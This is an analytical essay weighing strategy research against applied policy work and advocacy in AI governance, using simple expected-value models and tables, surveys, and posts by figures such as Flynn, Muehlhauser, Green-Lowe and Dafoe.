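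If some policies are good on nearly every view, the field can work on them without waiting for strategists. In the example, if the chance that a policy helps is already 90 per cent, acting now has an expected value of 80. Spending 20 units on infallible research would leave 80 units with a value of 1 each, which is also 80. Above 90 per cent, acting now is better than spending 20 units on research, however good the research is.

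Another way to act without the answers is to choose measures that don't depend on them. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026), which comes from outside the debate about extinction, concludes that governments can't rest their AI policy on one forecast of progress. Its recommendations include stronger public systems for reporting AI incidents, which would be useful whether AI advances quickly or slowly. However, the paper does not test its approach empirically.

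This kind of agreement covers less than it seems to. The experts in the GovAI survey endorsed practices for companies, but that doesn't settle what a law should require or which practice a regulator should insist on first. Flynn's list of safe recommendations to governments shows how much harder it is to agree when someone has to choose the means. He thought there were only three or perhaps four: fund safety research, commit to a principle of the common good, avoid arms races and, more tentatively, pay for joint research projects in neutral countries. Brundage, who had read a draft, doubted the fourth. He thought a big new project might leak information or politicise the subject, and suggested that governments could instead subsidise existing developers who opened themselves to inspection.

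People still disagree about the largest choices. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes four ways states might respond to advanced AI. In one, the US government races to build it and to establish sole control over its development worldwide. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Barnett and Scher work, favours an "off switch", the legal and technical means to restrict dangerous AI everywhere, followed by an internationally agreed halt. These two policies are close to the opposed ones in the example, since success at the first makes the second harder.

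People in the field also still disagree about the nature of the risk. The *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* collected answers in February 2026 from 59 people invited to a summit on existential risk. One question was whether more effort should go to preventing a takeover by misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues aims its designers didn't intend. Respondents who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more effort, while those who expected it later leaned clearly towards less. One critic guessed that the guests represented only about 30 per cent of the thinking on the subject, so the full range of opinion is probably wider. The first premise therefore holds for large choices such as whether to race or halt, but it gives no reason to delay work on pre-release testing.

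### Harm from a wrong goal

Flynn worried most about irreversible mistakes. A group that has just lobbied for a law will find it hard to get the opposite law passed, and an arms race is easier to start than to stop. Rozendal and colleagues added a smaller worry of the same kind, that someone who approaches the wrong officials, or the right ones badly, can make a government less willing to take extreme risks seriously later.

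The case for research is stronger if a bad policy does more harm than a good one does good. Suppose a policy that backfires does 2 units of harm per unit of effort. At 60 per cent confidence, each unit of effort is then worth 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, and acting now loses 20. If research comes first, each of the remaining 80 units is worth 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25, for a total of 20.

One version of the argument does not depend on any policy doing harm. *We Need Holistic AI Macrostrategy* argues that the best interventions on AI are probably more than a hundred times as effective as the median one, so a field that settles for a plausible intervention gives up most of what it could achieve. If that is right, even a small chance of finding a much better option justifies a lot of searching. Suppose a field has 100 units of effort, and an ordinary policy is certain to yield 1 per unit. If the field uses 20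 units on a search with a 1 per cent chance of finding a policy that yields 100 per unit, its expected total is about 159, compared with 100 if it doesn't search. But this conclusion depends on the hundredfold ratio, which is a guess. The post offers no data for it and relies on an analogy with the differences that effective altruists see between whole causes, such as global health and AI.

Waiting can do harm too. In 2017 a commenter who claimed an inside view of Washington used Flynn's point about irreversible choices to argue against waiting. If early laws are hard to undo, waiting risks leaving them to people who care less about getting them right, and who would then gain the standing to write the next ones. The commenter also thought it mattered whether officials first heard about AI as a safety problem or as a source of military advantage. Early mistakes could even be useful if they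 were reversible, because the field would learn from them while they did little damage.

Rozendal and colleagues accepted a good deal of this. They wrote that when someone else is about to take a step that is hard to reverse, it may be better to join in and limit the damage. They also suggested that people working on current AI policy should concentrate on the near and medium term, where they could learn from experience with less risk of lasting harm. Much of that work would count as applied policy research. This leaves an approach in which people act now where a mistake can be corrected and study the question first where it can't. Someone still has to work out which policies can be reversed, and the 2017 commenter proposed research on that question.

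Researchers also have less choice about when to act, because governments have begun to legislate on AI. Flynn could treat waiting as a way to keep options open because few AI laws existed. Once a legislature is considering a bill, researchers who wait for a clearer picture leave the drafting to others.

*The current bottleneck is political will not research*, a post from mid-2026 by the head of the French think tank CeSIA, answers the worry about locking in bad rules in another way. Its author replies that the existing regime is already flawed. He also thinks that if the chance of an AI takeover is about even, the danger of doing nothing far exceeds the danger of a poor law. (He says openly that he has an interest, because his organisation does the kind of work he recommends.)

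His second reply is incomplete, because a high risk of catastrophe makes both inaction and a counterproductive policy worse. If every gain and harm in the example were ten times as large, acting now would yield 200 and research first would yield 400, so research first would still be better. To reverse that ranking, he has to show either that delay is harmful or that the policy very probably helps. He believes both, and his argument depends on those claims.

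Rozendal and colleagues acknowledged that strategy research can do damage. Mapping ways for civilisation to end may give a malicious reader ideas, and poor work can confuse the people it was meant to guide. Strategists may also exaggerate how little anyone knows, so that careful people hold back while careless ones take the lead. Rozendal and colleagues still judged such research less likely to do direct harm than action, because other people have time to correct a general recommendation before anyone carries it out.

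### Whether research can find the answers

Rozendal and colleagues point to past successes. Research led to the realisation that AI and synthetic biology might each threaten human survival, which changed what many people worked on. Answers to other questions would change priorities again, such as how the total risk divides between causes and how likely civilisation would be to recover from a collapse.

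Muehlhauser wrote in 2021 that he and several others had spent years trying to work out which goals to pursue, and that it wasn't clear they knew much more than when they began. Matthijs Maas came to a similar view in *Strategic Perspectives on Long-term AI Governance* (2022), where he called the existing work rich and nuanced but said it hadn't persuaded a large part of the community to support any one plan.

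Maas also gave a reason not to treat disagreement as failure. He distinguished strategic clarity from two other things a field might want: *strategic consensus*, where (almost) everyone shares the same view of how to reach a good outcome, and *strategic coherence*, a weaker condition where different groups' efforts don't catastrophically interfere with one another. A field could have several clear plans and no consensus, and Maas thought such a portfolio might be better than a single plan.

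The portfolio works only if the plans are compatible. If the field in the example splits its 80 remaining units evenly between the two opposed policies, 40 units do good and 40 do harm whichever policy is right. The net benefit is zero, which is worse than acting at once on a guess that has a 60 per cent chance of being right. A group that studies liability and another that studies chip security can each follow its own plan. But if one group lobbies for a national AI project and another for an international halt, they cannot both be helping, and persistent disagreement between them is harmful.

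Slow progress may mean that a subject is young or exhausted. Rozendal and colleagues propose a model in which the value of each kind of research follows an S-shaped curve. Progress is slow at first because the questions are tangled, speeds up as each result leads to new questions, and slows again once researchers have either solved the big questions or found them intractable. They placed strategy research early enough on the curve for more effort to be very valuable. One commenter thought researchers had already found almost all the considerations they could reliably find with this method, though many more probably existed. He invited Rozendal and colleagues to prove him wrong within a few years.

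Both views predict little visible progress, so the lack of it doesn't show which one is right. A better sign is whether each piece of work produces narrower questions that someone else can answer.

Strategic answers are also hard to check. Flynn believed he could recognise good disentanglement research, much as he could appreciate a great novel, but he couldn't explain how people produced it. When readers asked for examples from other fields, one person suggested Thomas Schelling on nuclear strategy and Ronald Coase in economics. Those are good examples, but that person had decades of hindsight, and nobody has counted the theorists of the same period who seemed as impressive and turned out to be wrong.

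A commenter with experience of the medical establishment put the objection more bluntly, saying that ten clever outsiders theorising about how medicine works would produce nonsense that an insider could refute in minutes. The commenter thought that because AI strategy depends on governments and companies that are just as complicated, practical experience inside them might be worth more than conceptual skill. Muehlhauser came close to agreeing, and advised most people who wanted to do this research to work first in a government or a leading AI company, ideally both.

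Poor feedback also undermines the arithmetic. In the example, research that is right 75 per cent of the time gains the field 20 units of value compared with acting at once. Research that is right only 60 per cent of the time loses it 4, because the field is no more likely to be right than before and has 80 units to spend instead of 100. If nobody can tell the two kinds of research apart, the field can't know whether its strategists have helped.

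The best reply is to ask smaller questions. Apart from Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, the research since 2015 that Muehlhauser listed as most informative to him was OpenAI and Open Philanthropy's work on AI trends and timelines, and CSET's studies of the semiconductor supply chain. Other researchers can check much of this work against data, even when they disagree about what it implies.

Ben Garfinkel, who commented on a draft of Flynn's post, described how small questions could add up to a strategy. He wanted a good list of the ways AI might develop, so that people could say a policy would help in scenarios A and B but not in C. Eight years later, Barnett and Scher did something similar by attaching a catalogue of research questions to each of their four scenarios, so researchers can see which larger choice each answer would inform.

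MIRI's agenda also shows the limits of the method, because it already contains a verdict on the scenarios. The *Summary* (2026) concludes that only building an off switch, and probably using it, avoids unacceptable levels of catastrophic harm. A reader who prefers another scenario can still use the agenda's questions, but they won't settle which future to aim for.

*We Need Holistic AI Macrostrategy* makes a more optimistic case. Its author had thought such work mostly hopeless but reconsidered as AGI came to look closer, because forecasting five or ten years ahead is easier than forecasting twenty. The success of large language models also suggested what the first very capable systems would be like, and the computing power such systems would need narrowed the list of companies likely to build them.

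The discussion below the post shows how uncertain its assumptions were. A reader pointed out that the argument seemed to assume a fast takeoff, meaning a short interval between AI that is not yet extraordinary and AI that could control the world. The author first estimated that this interval would last a year or two, but after more thought withdrew that estimate and gave a median of about three and a half years, with a 90 per cent range from six months to 15 years. A plan built on the first estimate might look quite different from one built on the second, and the range includes both.

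More research may not narrow such ranges much. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) says that experts may keep disagreeing until events show who was right, so decision-makers can't wait for consensus. It advises funders to support research that reduces uncertainty relevant to a decision. This makes the third premise narrower and easier to defend. A strategy project is worth funding if some plausible answer would lead an identifiable group to act differently, and if researchers can obtain evidence that could support that answer.

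### Who would use the answers

If the fourth premise is true, the potential gain is large. Flynn compared the dozens or hundreds of people who might use the answers to builders who can't frame a house until the foundation is finished.

Muehlhauser estimated that only a few thousand people in the world were primarily longtermists, and very few of them could work on AI governance. If he knew which intermediate goals were good, he could also pay people who had never heard of longtermism to pursue them. Without that knowledge, he had to rely on people who shared his aims and could work out for themselves which goals to pursue.

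The result in the example depends heavily on the size of the later workforce. If the field will eventually have 1,000 units of effort, acting on the original guess yields 200. If it uses the same 20 units for research, the other 980 yield 490. Research now needs a success rate of just over 60.2 per cent to match the original guess, so almost any improvement makes it worthwhile. A field that expects to grow quickly has good reason to do its strategic thinking early, before hundreds of people have built careers on one policy.

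However, Flynn was wrong to expect applied work to wait for strategy. Hundreds of people have gone into applied work while the basic strategic questions stayed open, so strategy was not a bottleneck in the sense of blocking that work. Only a weaker version of his argument holds, which is that those people might have done more good with better strategic direction.

They would also have to follow the researchers' advice. If only half of the 80 remaining units in the original example follow it and the rest follow the old guess, the total is 28 rather than 40. Research breaks even when a sixth of the remaining units follow the advice, but strategy papers can fall short of even that small share if only other strategists read them. According to *We Need Holistic AI Macrostrategy*, some people in AI governance had fairly complete strategic models, but those models hadn't spread through the wider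 AI safety community. Muehlhauser wanted such work to be probably correct, convincing to others and thorough enough to guide action, and he thought meeting all three conditions at once was very hard.

The head of CeSIA thinks the field no longer lacks directions. His post, *The current bottleneck is political will not research*, cites SaferAI's ratings of AI companies' safety practices. The best company scored 35 per cent. A company that combined all the best practices already in use in the industry would score 59 per cent, so companies could improve a great deal without new ideas.

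His evidence is good for known practices, which also had broad support in the GovAI survey. It is much less useful for deciding whether to seek a national project or an international halt, where the people who might act disagree on the direction. Rozendal and colleagues had already allowed for his point in 2019, writing that if enough usable knowledge existed but few people were willing to act on it, the field would do better to lobby those with influence.

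### Whether more people would help

*We Need Holistic AI Macrostrategy* guessed that fewer than 20 people were mainly trying to build complete strategic models, compared with hundreds working in some way on alignment, the problem of making AI do what its designers intend. The post distinguishes these models from estimates of single quantities, such as the date of AGI. Such estimates have to be considered together before they can guide a choice. For instance, a line of research that needs 15 years is a poor bet for someone who expects AGI in 10.

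Even if few researchers work on strategy, the next one may not add much. The example shows that 20 units of research are better than none, but funders usually decide whether to add to existing research. If the first 10 units raise the chance of success to 74 per cent and the next 10 raise it only to 75, stopping after 10 leaves 90 units worth 0.48 each, or 43.2 in total, while going on to 20 leaves 80 units worth 0.5 each, or 40 in total. Whether strategy research has passed the point where more of it lowers the total depends on how much researchers have already found, which is the subject of the S-curve dispute.

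The field may also have trouble using more money. Flynn thought that talent for disentanglement was rare and that only past success predicted it. Muehlhauser found it hard to define strategic projects that people could do well without sharing his concern for the far future. Both described a shortage of suitable people that a larger budget alone wouldn't fix. Narrower questions also help with this shortage, because an economist or an engineer can answer one without judging the whole situation.

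One such question concerns the danger that a small group could use AI to seize power, and it has support even from people who want effort to move towards policy. In the 2026 *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk*, respondents most often chose advocacy and policy among the fields that should receive significantly more resources, but 43 of the 59 also wanted more effort on this danger. Some of the summit's recommended reading had argued for making it a priority, which may have influenced the answers.

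The head of CeSIA would like to fund research on whether a takeover by people using AI would be worse than a takeover by AI itself, because the answer could prove his post wrong. If it would be worse, advocates who persuade governments to bring AI under central control might be increasing the greater danger. Someone drafting a law to create such control has a practical reason to want that question answered first.

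## The case for putting more effort into applied policy

Officials write, vote on and enforce AI rules whether or not anyone has settled the strategic questions behind them. People who want more effort to go into applied policy start from that fact and make four independent arguments. First, governments are deciding now, and early rules may last. Second, applied researchers find out sooner when they are wrong. Third, general findings seldom reach anyone with the power to act on them. Fourth, governments have announced rules that they lack the technical means to enforce.

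Jason Green-Lowe's 2025 series *An Activist View of AI Governance* also argues that the field employs too many researchers for its few advocates. The series began partly as an appeal for money for his own advocacy group.

### Governments are already deciding

Research can inform a vote only if it is finished beforehand. *The current bottleneck is political will not research* notes that enforcement of the EU's code of practice was due to start on 2 August 2026. Its author, the head of CeSIA, wants research on which demands the EU's AI Office should make of companies first. Industry is already lobbying in Brussels. He cites a count by Corporate Europe Observatory, which tracks lobbying there, of 97 meetings on AI that senior European Commission officials held in 2023, of which 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics.

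The argument is stronger if early rules last, because a mistake in the text then does harm for longer. Its supporters mostly assume that early rules will last, but President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI less than 15 months after Biden signed it. Statutes are harder to repeal than executive orders, so the assumption is safer for the AI Act.

A rule can also have political effects that continue after the rule is gone. One reader of *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now*, the fourth post in the series, thought the Biden order had turned Republicans against a subject that used to be fairly neutral, and that the damage would last. Green-Lowe thought the opposition was weak, because the Republican staff he met in 2025 weren't hostile to reducing catastrophic risk. But he called it careless to push for an order that only one party supported, especially since he expected this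 one to reduce the risk only slightly.

If early rules last, that can also be a reason to hold back from making them. According to the head of CeSIA, the policy analyst Dean Ball takes superintelligence fairly seriously but distrusts the US government's competence and motives. Ball expects a bias towards action to lock in bad rules, and prefers light regulation.

Ball's objection is a good argument against lobbying for a particular bill, but a much weaker one against applied research, because a researcher may conclude that the bill is bad. If Congress is going to vote anyway, someone who shares Ball's worry has good reason to look for clauses that will do lasting harm, or to draft expiry dates for them.

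In *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now*, Green-Lowe also answers the claim that people know too little to act. He argues that radical uncertainty is appropriate only at the beginning of a field. Gregor Mendel could hardly have proposed laws to protect biodiversity while people still disagreed about what made species different, but today nobody doubts that protecting wetlands helps. Green-Lowe thinks AI governance has passed the same point. At a minimum, he wants a company to consult someone else before it deploys a billion-dollar model. That could be an insurer, an auditor, a regulator, a defence lawyer or a safety researcher with whistleblower protection. He adds that Muehlhauser, who reported little agreement in 2021, named some policies in 2023 that he tentatively thought would help.

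This minimum is modest enough to be convincing. Green-Lowe also claims that any of a wide range of regulations would be better than the status quo, but that doesn't follow from the danger of superintelligence. Whether a regulation would be an improvement depends on what it would make companies do, which is a question for applied researchers.

### Applied researchers find out sooner when they are wrong

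*A lot of EA-orientated research doesn't seem sufficiently focused on impact*, a post about research by effective altruists (EA), says that researchers get little feedback on whether their work changes anything, so they can persuade themselves that the abstract questions they enjoy are also the important ones. It recommends setting a high bar for research that is unlikely to change what a decision-maker does.

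When Green-Lowe's group drafted a model law to create a new federal office, people kept asking which Cabinet department would run it. His staff studied how the departments were organised and talked to employees of NIST, the federal standards agency, who had no interest in enforcing AI safety rules. The group concluded that the Commerce Department would need a new regulatory office, and Senator Mitt Romney proposed the same thing in December 2024. A literature review would probably have missed the problem, because academics seldom write about what NIST's employees want.

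But feedback from officials mostly shows whether they like a proposal and could carry it out, not whether it would make a catastrophe less likely. Green-Lowe suggests that researchers ask themselves which officials they spoke to this month, whether any changed their minds, and what they promised to do. The head of CeSIA would judge work in AI governance by the number of minds it moves. Both tests measure influence, so a good lobbyist for a chipmaker would pass them too.

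A narrower version of the argument still holds, because some feedback concerns facts, such as whether an agency would accept a new duty, whether a chip can report its location, or how many models a threshold would cover. Researchers can often learn within months that they got such a fact wrong, and a policy that depends on the error won't work whatever its goal. They can therefore use practical feedback to rule out proposals, but not to decide which goal to pursue.

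Readers also held the post on EA research to its own standard. Its author had left out all examples to avoid antagonising anyone, and one reader replied that this made the post "more of a hypothesis than an argument".

### General findings rarely reach a decision-maker

Green-Lowe estimated how much time a congressional staffer can give to one proposal. Suppose the staffer works 3,000 hours a year and covers six policy areas, which leaves 500 hours for each. If technology and telecoms contain 20 topics, AI gets 25 of those hours. If people are promoting 25 AI proposals, each gets one hour a year, which he reduced to 20 or 30 minutes to allow for interruptions. These figures are all guesses, but a staffer with three times as much time would still have little use for a 70-page paper.

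In a comment on the post on EA research, someone who sets up AI governance inside companies and public bodies made a similar point, estimating that "roughly 0% of decision-makers" read academic research. The commenter said they learn from their staff, consultants, newsletters and conferences instead, except in law, where many of the people who publish also take part in decisions. This is one person's experience, and that person's job is to provide the missing connection between research and decision-makers.

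A finding can get lost each time one person hands it to another. Suppose a general theory has to pass from its author to a policy analyst, a drafter, an advocate and an official, and each of the four handovers succeeds half the time. The theory then has a 1 in 16 chance of affecting a decision. A finished draft needs only the last two handovers, so its chance is 1 in 4. On these numbers, the theory has to do four times as much good when it succeeds to be worth the same effort. Strategists can reasonably claim that some theories would do that much good, since a correct answer about which goal to pursue could redirect hundreds of people. The longer chain is therefore a reason to favor applied work, but not a decisive one.

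General work can also reach people without going through most of the chain. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very fast AI progress, reached some of the 100 to 1,000 people whom the head of CeSIA most wants to persuade, and he would like to see more scenarios like it. A commenter who admired the team behind it still thought they spent too much time on long forecasts and too little on meeting important people and developing recommendations.

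Researchers can improve their chances of reaching someone with authority without changing their subject. Green-Lowe would have a researcher who has spent four weeks on a paper spend another eight hours, or 5 per cent of that time, getting it to such a person. Responding to an open consultation takes even less effort. The head of CeSIA searched the 1,534 submissions to a United Nations dialogue on AI governance and found only 32 that mentioned biological risk and one that used the word "takeover". A reader who had an AI model search by meaning found 108 submissions, or 7 per cent, that raised loss of control or something close to it. A careful submission on either subject would still stand out. Strategists can take both of these steps too, so they are a reason for better communication more than for applied research.

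John Wentworth, who does not work in AI governance, objects to one kind of general work, research on AI timelines. In a comment below his post *What I Would Do If I Were Working On AI Governance* (2023), he said that timelines were at least ten and perhaps a hundred times more prominent among effective altruists and on forums like LessWrong than their use for strategy justified. He would leave the subject to people who blog about it in their spare time. He thought the serious forecasts simplified the problem with implausible assumptions and then drew nonsensical conclusions, although they could be useful as toy models. His main example of such a forecast was the biological anchors report.

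He didn't say how he would measure prominence or usefulness, so the multiples only show how strongly he felt. He also didn't want everyone to move to applied policy. He thought strategy research on which intermediate goals to pursue could be valuable if people reasoned backwards from the outcome they wanted to avoid and tried hard to find flaws in their own ideas. His complaint therefore supports moving forecasters to both applied policy and other strategy research.

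### Governments can't enforce some of what they have announced

Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, compared policy documents from the European Union, the United States and China with what machine-learning researchers could actually do. They found gaps in four areas:

- **Data.** The AI Act expects developers of high-risk systems to look for bias in their data, but researchers have no agreed way to turn fairness into something they can measure.
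- **Compute.** Developers must notify the European Commission when a model passes the training threshold, but regulators had no method of verifying whether someone was training a large model.
- **Models.** The AI Act and Biden's order both called for adversarial testing. For many risks no test existed, and where one did, people were unsure how well it captured the risk.
- **Outputs.** Biden's order promoted ways to detect synthetic content. AI-generated text, images and video remained hard to detect unless the developer had added a watermark.

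Governments also lacked people who could close these gaps. Reuel and colleagues cite figures showing that in 2017, fewer than 1 per cent of new AI PhDs in the United States went into government, while more than 65 per cent joined companies. They give the Boeing 737 crashes as an example of the risk of lacking expertise. Engineers at the aviation regulator did not fully understand the flight-control software, and the regulator wrongly treated it as low-risk and so did not examine it more closely.

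Some of this has changed. Biden's order is no longer in force, so some of the promises that the United States could not keep no longer apply. The British, American and European AI offices had about 85 staff between them by September 2025, by McAleese's count. CeSIA is working with the EU's AI Office on tests for harmful manipulation. But according to the 2026 paper on hardware-level governance, regulators still can't independently check developers' compute figures, just as they couldn't in 2024.

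An obvious objection is that engineers have to fill these gaps, and a political theorist who gives up strategy work won't be able to design a chip that counts its own operations. Reuel and colleagues addressed their appeal to machine-learning researchers and planned their own research agenda on the subject.

The missing work also includes decisions outside engineering, such as what a company must report, what evidence would show that it had complied, and who is qualified to audit it. Reuel and colleagues point out that standards bodies make many of these decisions and depend heavily on the industry they are setting standards for. Lawyers and social scientists who understand the technology can help with this work. Policy researchers can also look for a different rule that regulators can check today. The gap is therefore an excellent reason to hire technical people but a weaker reason to reassign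 the field's existing strategists.

The head of CeSIA argues in *The current bottleneck is political will not research* that political will probably won't rise fast enough unaided, and that basic verification is already good enough to start with. He is answering a related view, that political will is going to rise by itself and verification will then be the constraint. If he is right, better verification tools matter more for enforcing a strict agreement than for getting a first one.

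### Green-Lowe's argument about numbers

Green-Lowe begins with the incentives of AI companies, which keep most of the profit from releasing a risky model while everyone shares the danger. He thinks people understand this problem well enough and that explaining it better won't solve it. A good technical safety method may spread by itself because companies want reliable products, but a good regulation won't, since companies have reasons to resist it and politicians have little time to notice it.

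He writes the expected value of AI governance work as Q × P, where Q is the quality of the ideas and P is the power of the advocacy. If P is close to zero, better ideas add almost no value. On this view, research helps only through advocates, so a researcher is worth more when there are more advocates to help.

From this he concludes that a supporting group should be smaller than the group it supports. A construction crew of 1,000 can use a full-time surveyor, but in a crew of two, both people should be building houses. Groups further from the goal should be smaller still. He thinks perhaps 10 or 20 per cent of the field should draft policies. Because the United States had fewer than 60 advocates, he doubts that anyone should comment full-time on other people's proposals. He counted 202.5 researchers and 55.75 advocates, and wants as many researchers as possible to become advocates. The head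 of CeSIA uses the same figures and suggests having one advocate, or even three, for each researcher.

Green-Lowe's best evidence is how little some congressional offices knew. In December 2024, at least five were surprised to hear that existing whistleblower laws don't cover AI developers. The following April, the director of a district office asked him for material explaining what a data centre is. An advocate can fill gaps like these in a short conversation, without any new research.

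### Testing the arithmetic

We can use a simple model to test how much of his conclusion follows from multiplication. In it, influence equals the number of advocates, A, times the number of researchers, R. The model is only an illustration and treats everyone within a group as equally good.

| Split of 258.25 people | Advocates | Researchers | A × R | Change from Green-Lowe's count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
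| Green-Lowe's count | 55.75 | 202.5 | 11,289 | – |
| 20 researchers become advocates | 75.75 | 182.5 | 13,824 | +22% |
| Even split | 129.1 | 129.1 | 16,673 | +48% |
| Three advocates per researcher | 193.7 | 64.6 | 12,505 | +11% |
| Count reversed | 202.5 | 55.75 | 11,289 | 0% |

In the model, an even split between researchers and advocates is best, so moving people into advocacy helps only until the numbers are equal. The first 20 moves achieve nearly half the possible gain. Reversing the present numbers would be no better than leaving them as they are.

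That stronger claim holds only if advocacy matters more than research. Suppose influence is A^a × R^b, where A and R are the numbers of advocates and researchers, and a and b measure how strongly each number matters. At the best split, where moving one more person in either direction gains nothing, a/A = b/R, so the best ratio of advocates to researchers is a/b. Advocates should outnumber researchers only if a is larger than b, and three advocates per researcher is best only if a is three times b. The present split would be best if b were about 3.6 times a.

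The size of the gain also depends on a and b. If both equal 1, doubling both groups quadruples their influence, which seems generous. If both equal one half, doubling both groups doubles their influence. An even split is still best, but it beats the present one by 22 per cent rather than 48.

The surveyor example gives a reason to think advocacy does count for more. Carpenters can build a house without a surveyor, but in the model advocates achieve nothing without researchers. Real advocates can use research finished years ago. Suppose the usable past research equals K years of one researcher's work, so that influence over the coming year is A × (K + R). If K is 100, which is about half of what the present researchers produce in a year, the best split is about 179 advocates to 79 researchers. If K is 258.25 or more, everyone should spend the year on advocacy. Green-Lowe's claim therefore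 depends on his belief that the field has a large backlog of good ideas.

But the backlog model covers only the next year. Research on AI goes out of date quickly, and a field that stopped doing it would soon have less to advocate. The model's result also depends on how many kinds of supporting work are necessary. If advocates need both drafters and commentators, and influence is the product of the three groups' sizes, the best split is a third each, or two researchers for every advocate.

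The model also assumes that a researcher who changes jobs becomes as good as a professional advocate. Green-Lowe says that the best advocates are usually extroverts who enjoy meeting strangers, and that such people are uncommon in research. If a converted researcher is only half as effective as a professional, the best policy in the simple A × R model is to move about 45 people, which raises influence by only 9 per cent. The case for hiring new advocates is then much stronger than the case for retraining researchers. One reader of *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now* argued that the two jobs need different talents, but he was thinking of technical AI researchers and agreed with Green-Lowe after learning that the series was about governance researchers.

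Headcounts are a crude measure of influence. When a critic questioned his use of the number of corporate lobbyists, Green-Lowe agreed that it was a poor guide to influence and that total spending would be better. His own ratio has the same flaw, since one advocate trusted by a committee chair may achieve more than ten unknown ones.

### What the ratio leaves out

Like Green-Lowe's count, these models treat all research alike. The kind of research matters if advocates can use only some of it. Suppose they can use a quarter, so that influence is A × R/4. If researchers switched topics so that advocates could use half, influence would double without anyone becoming an advocate. This gain is about twice the gain from balancing the two groups perfectly. An even split between the groups would still be best.

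How many people should do advocacy is therefore a separate question from what the rest should study. For instance, turning chip engineers into lobbyists improves the ratio of advocates to researchers, but the field loses applied research.

Some of the replies to *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now* show why that loss could matter. One reader worried that investment would shift to countries with lighter rules. Another answered that AI companies were very unlikely to stop selling to Americans. The first replied that American cloud companies might then offer Chinese models, such as DeepSeek's, instead of training their own. Green-Lowe was willing to give up a little American influence to lower the risk of catastrophe. How much influence the US would lose under a given rule is an applied question that adding more advocates wouldn't answer.

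### Orphaned policies

Green-Lowe bases his case for applied research on what he calls orphaned policies, ideas that researchers have proposed but nobody has turned into a usable text and taken to decision-makers. He listed eleven, and a reader who was not a policy professional gave quick opinions on ten of them.

| Idea | What Green-Lowe found missing in 2025 | The reader's opinion |
|---|---|---|
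| AI companies promise to share windfall profits | Wording for a company charter | Good, but not critical |
| Antitrust waiver so that companies can agree safety standards | A letter for the Justice Department to sign | Good |
| Strict liability for harm from AI | Bills for all 50 states | None given |
| More visas for AI researchers | Who would qualify, and under what authority | Might do harm, because of espionage |
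| Compulsory insurance | Minimum cover, deductibles and exclusions | Might do harm, because insured companies may take more risks |
| Public grants for safety research | How much money researchers could use well | Hard to spend usefully |
| International crisis hotline | Staff, authority and procedures | Good |
| Monitoring of large computing clusters | Inspectors, penalties and the cost of new hardware | Good |
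| Limits on autonomous weapons | Treaty text and a justified technical limit | Might do harm, because the result could be unstable |
| Industry standards | Scorecards and sample agreements | Could create false security |
| Access to models for outside researchers | Minimum terms that companies could sign | Not worth the political effort |

For each idea, Green-Lowe wants someone to write the bill, letter or charter clause. Failing that, he wants a paper that takes a side and names the people who would act. For example, he would rather read that the Department of Energy should hire three people to collect annual reports on two named types of chip than that the government could make owners of advanced chips register their location. His model is a paper by the Federation of American Scientists on an early warning system for AI, which gave a budget, a staff estimate and a home for the new office.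 He contrasts it with a 55-page overview of catastrophic risks that devoted about six pages to what to do, covering several policies for each of four kinds of risk.

The practitioner who said that decision-makers don't read academic research also doubted that anyone could write a ready-made policy for officials. Even with a career in making and applying AI policy, this person saw too many local factors to allow for. This is a good reason not to expect a legislature to adopt a researcher's draft as written. But the draft is useful even if officials rewrite it, because its author has to choose an agency, a penalty and a definition, which gives other people something specific to object to.

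Green-Lowe thought it was right for the field to have many more proposals than legislative drafts, even five or ten for every draft, since people should discard weak ideas at every stage. But he objected to spending five or ten times as long on the ideas as on the drafts, and he knew of no organisation that specialised in turning general proposals into legislation.

The reader couldn't tell whether three of the policies would help or harm, which also weakens the claim that the field has already done the necessary thinking. Applied researchers can settle some of those doubts while they draft. For example, whether insured companies take more risks depends partly on the deductible, and the danger of espionage depends on who gets a visa. Other doubts are strategic. Green-Lowe supports the visas partly because he thinks a larger American lead over China would leave companies more room to invest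 in safety, and drafting won't show whether that is true.

The entry on weapons shows how a small applied project could improve an existing proposal. Stuart Russell had suggested banning autonomous weapons that weigh less than 400 grams, to prevent swarms that attack people while still allowing weapons that destroy tanks. Green-Lowe thought the figure came from an 1868 declaration on exploding musket balls. An engineer could look for a better limit by working out the minimum weight of a drone that can disable a tank.

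## What past research shows about influence on decisions

In a 2020 essay on the Future of Humanity Institute's website, Allan Dafoe described the *product model* of research, in which a project is worth funding because it answers a specific, important question. His example was research on a COVID-19 vaccine, where everyone knew in advance what a useful result would be. The model also fits an engineer who works out a weight limit for drones in the hope that diplomats will write it into a treaty.

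Dafoe thought the product model missed most of the value of AI governance research. Under the *field-building model*, which he preferred, research matters mainly because of what it does for people. They gain expertise, contacts and the standing to be heard, and they train newcomers. Dafoe estimated that "perhaps ~80%" of the value came from such things rather than from the findings. For technical research on AI safety he put the share at more than half. He gave no calculation for either figure, and as head of a centre that trained young researchers he had a stake in the answer. (He later took a post at DeepMind, which he discussed with 80,000 Hours.)

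Dafoe's main evidence was the early history of nuclear weapons. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913, which helped the physicist Leo Szilard see the danger of an arms race early. But when governments tried to bring the bomb under international control in 1945 and 1946, the outcome depended on details Wells could not have foreseen, such as bargaining over Eastern Europe and the personalities of Truman and Stalin. The most serious plan, the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, needed scientists such as Robert Oppenheimer who could work out the technical side quickly. General Leslie Groves nearly stopped it, and Bernard Baruch then presented it badly. Dafoe concluded that any plan for the international control of AI written many years ahead was almost certain to fail, but that the people who wrote it would be better prepared to write the next one.

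If he is right that 80 per cent of the value comes from field-building, researchers may worry too much about picking the topic with the most valuable findings. For example, if two topics each have 80 units of field-building value, and their findings are worth 40 and 20 units, the totals are 120 and 100. Doubling the value of the findings adds only a fifth to the total. A researcher who would learn much more from the second topic should probably choose it.

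Topics also differ in how much of the knowledge gained from them can be reused. Someone who studies how chips are made can later advise on export controls, training thresholds or a treaty. Knowledge of one clause of one bill is less reusable if the bill fails, though the researcher keeps the contacts. Under the field-building model, it is therefore better to study subjects with several possible uses, which exist in both applied and strategy research.

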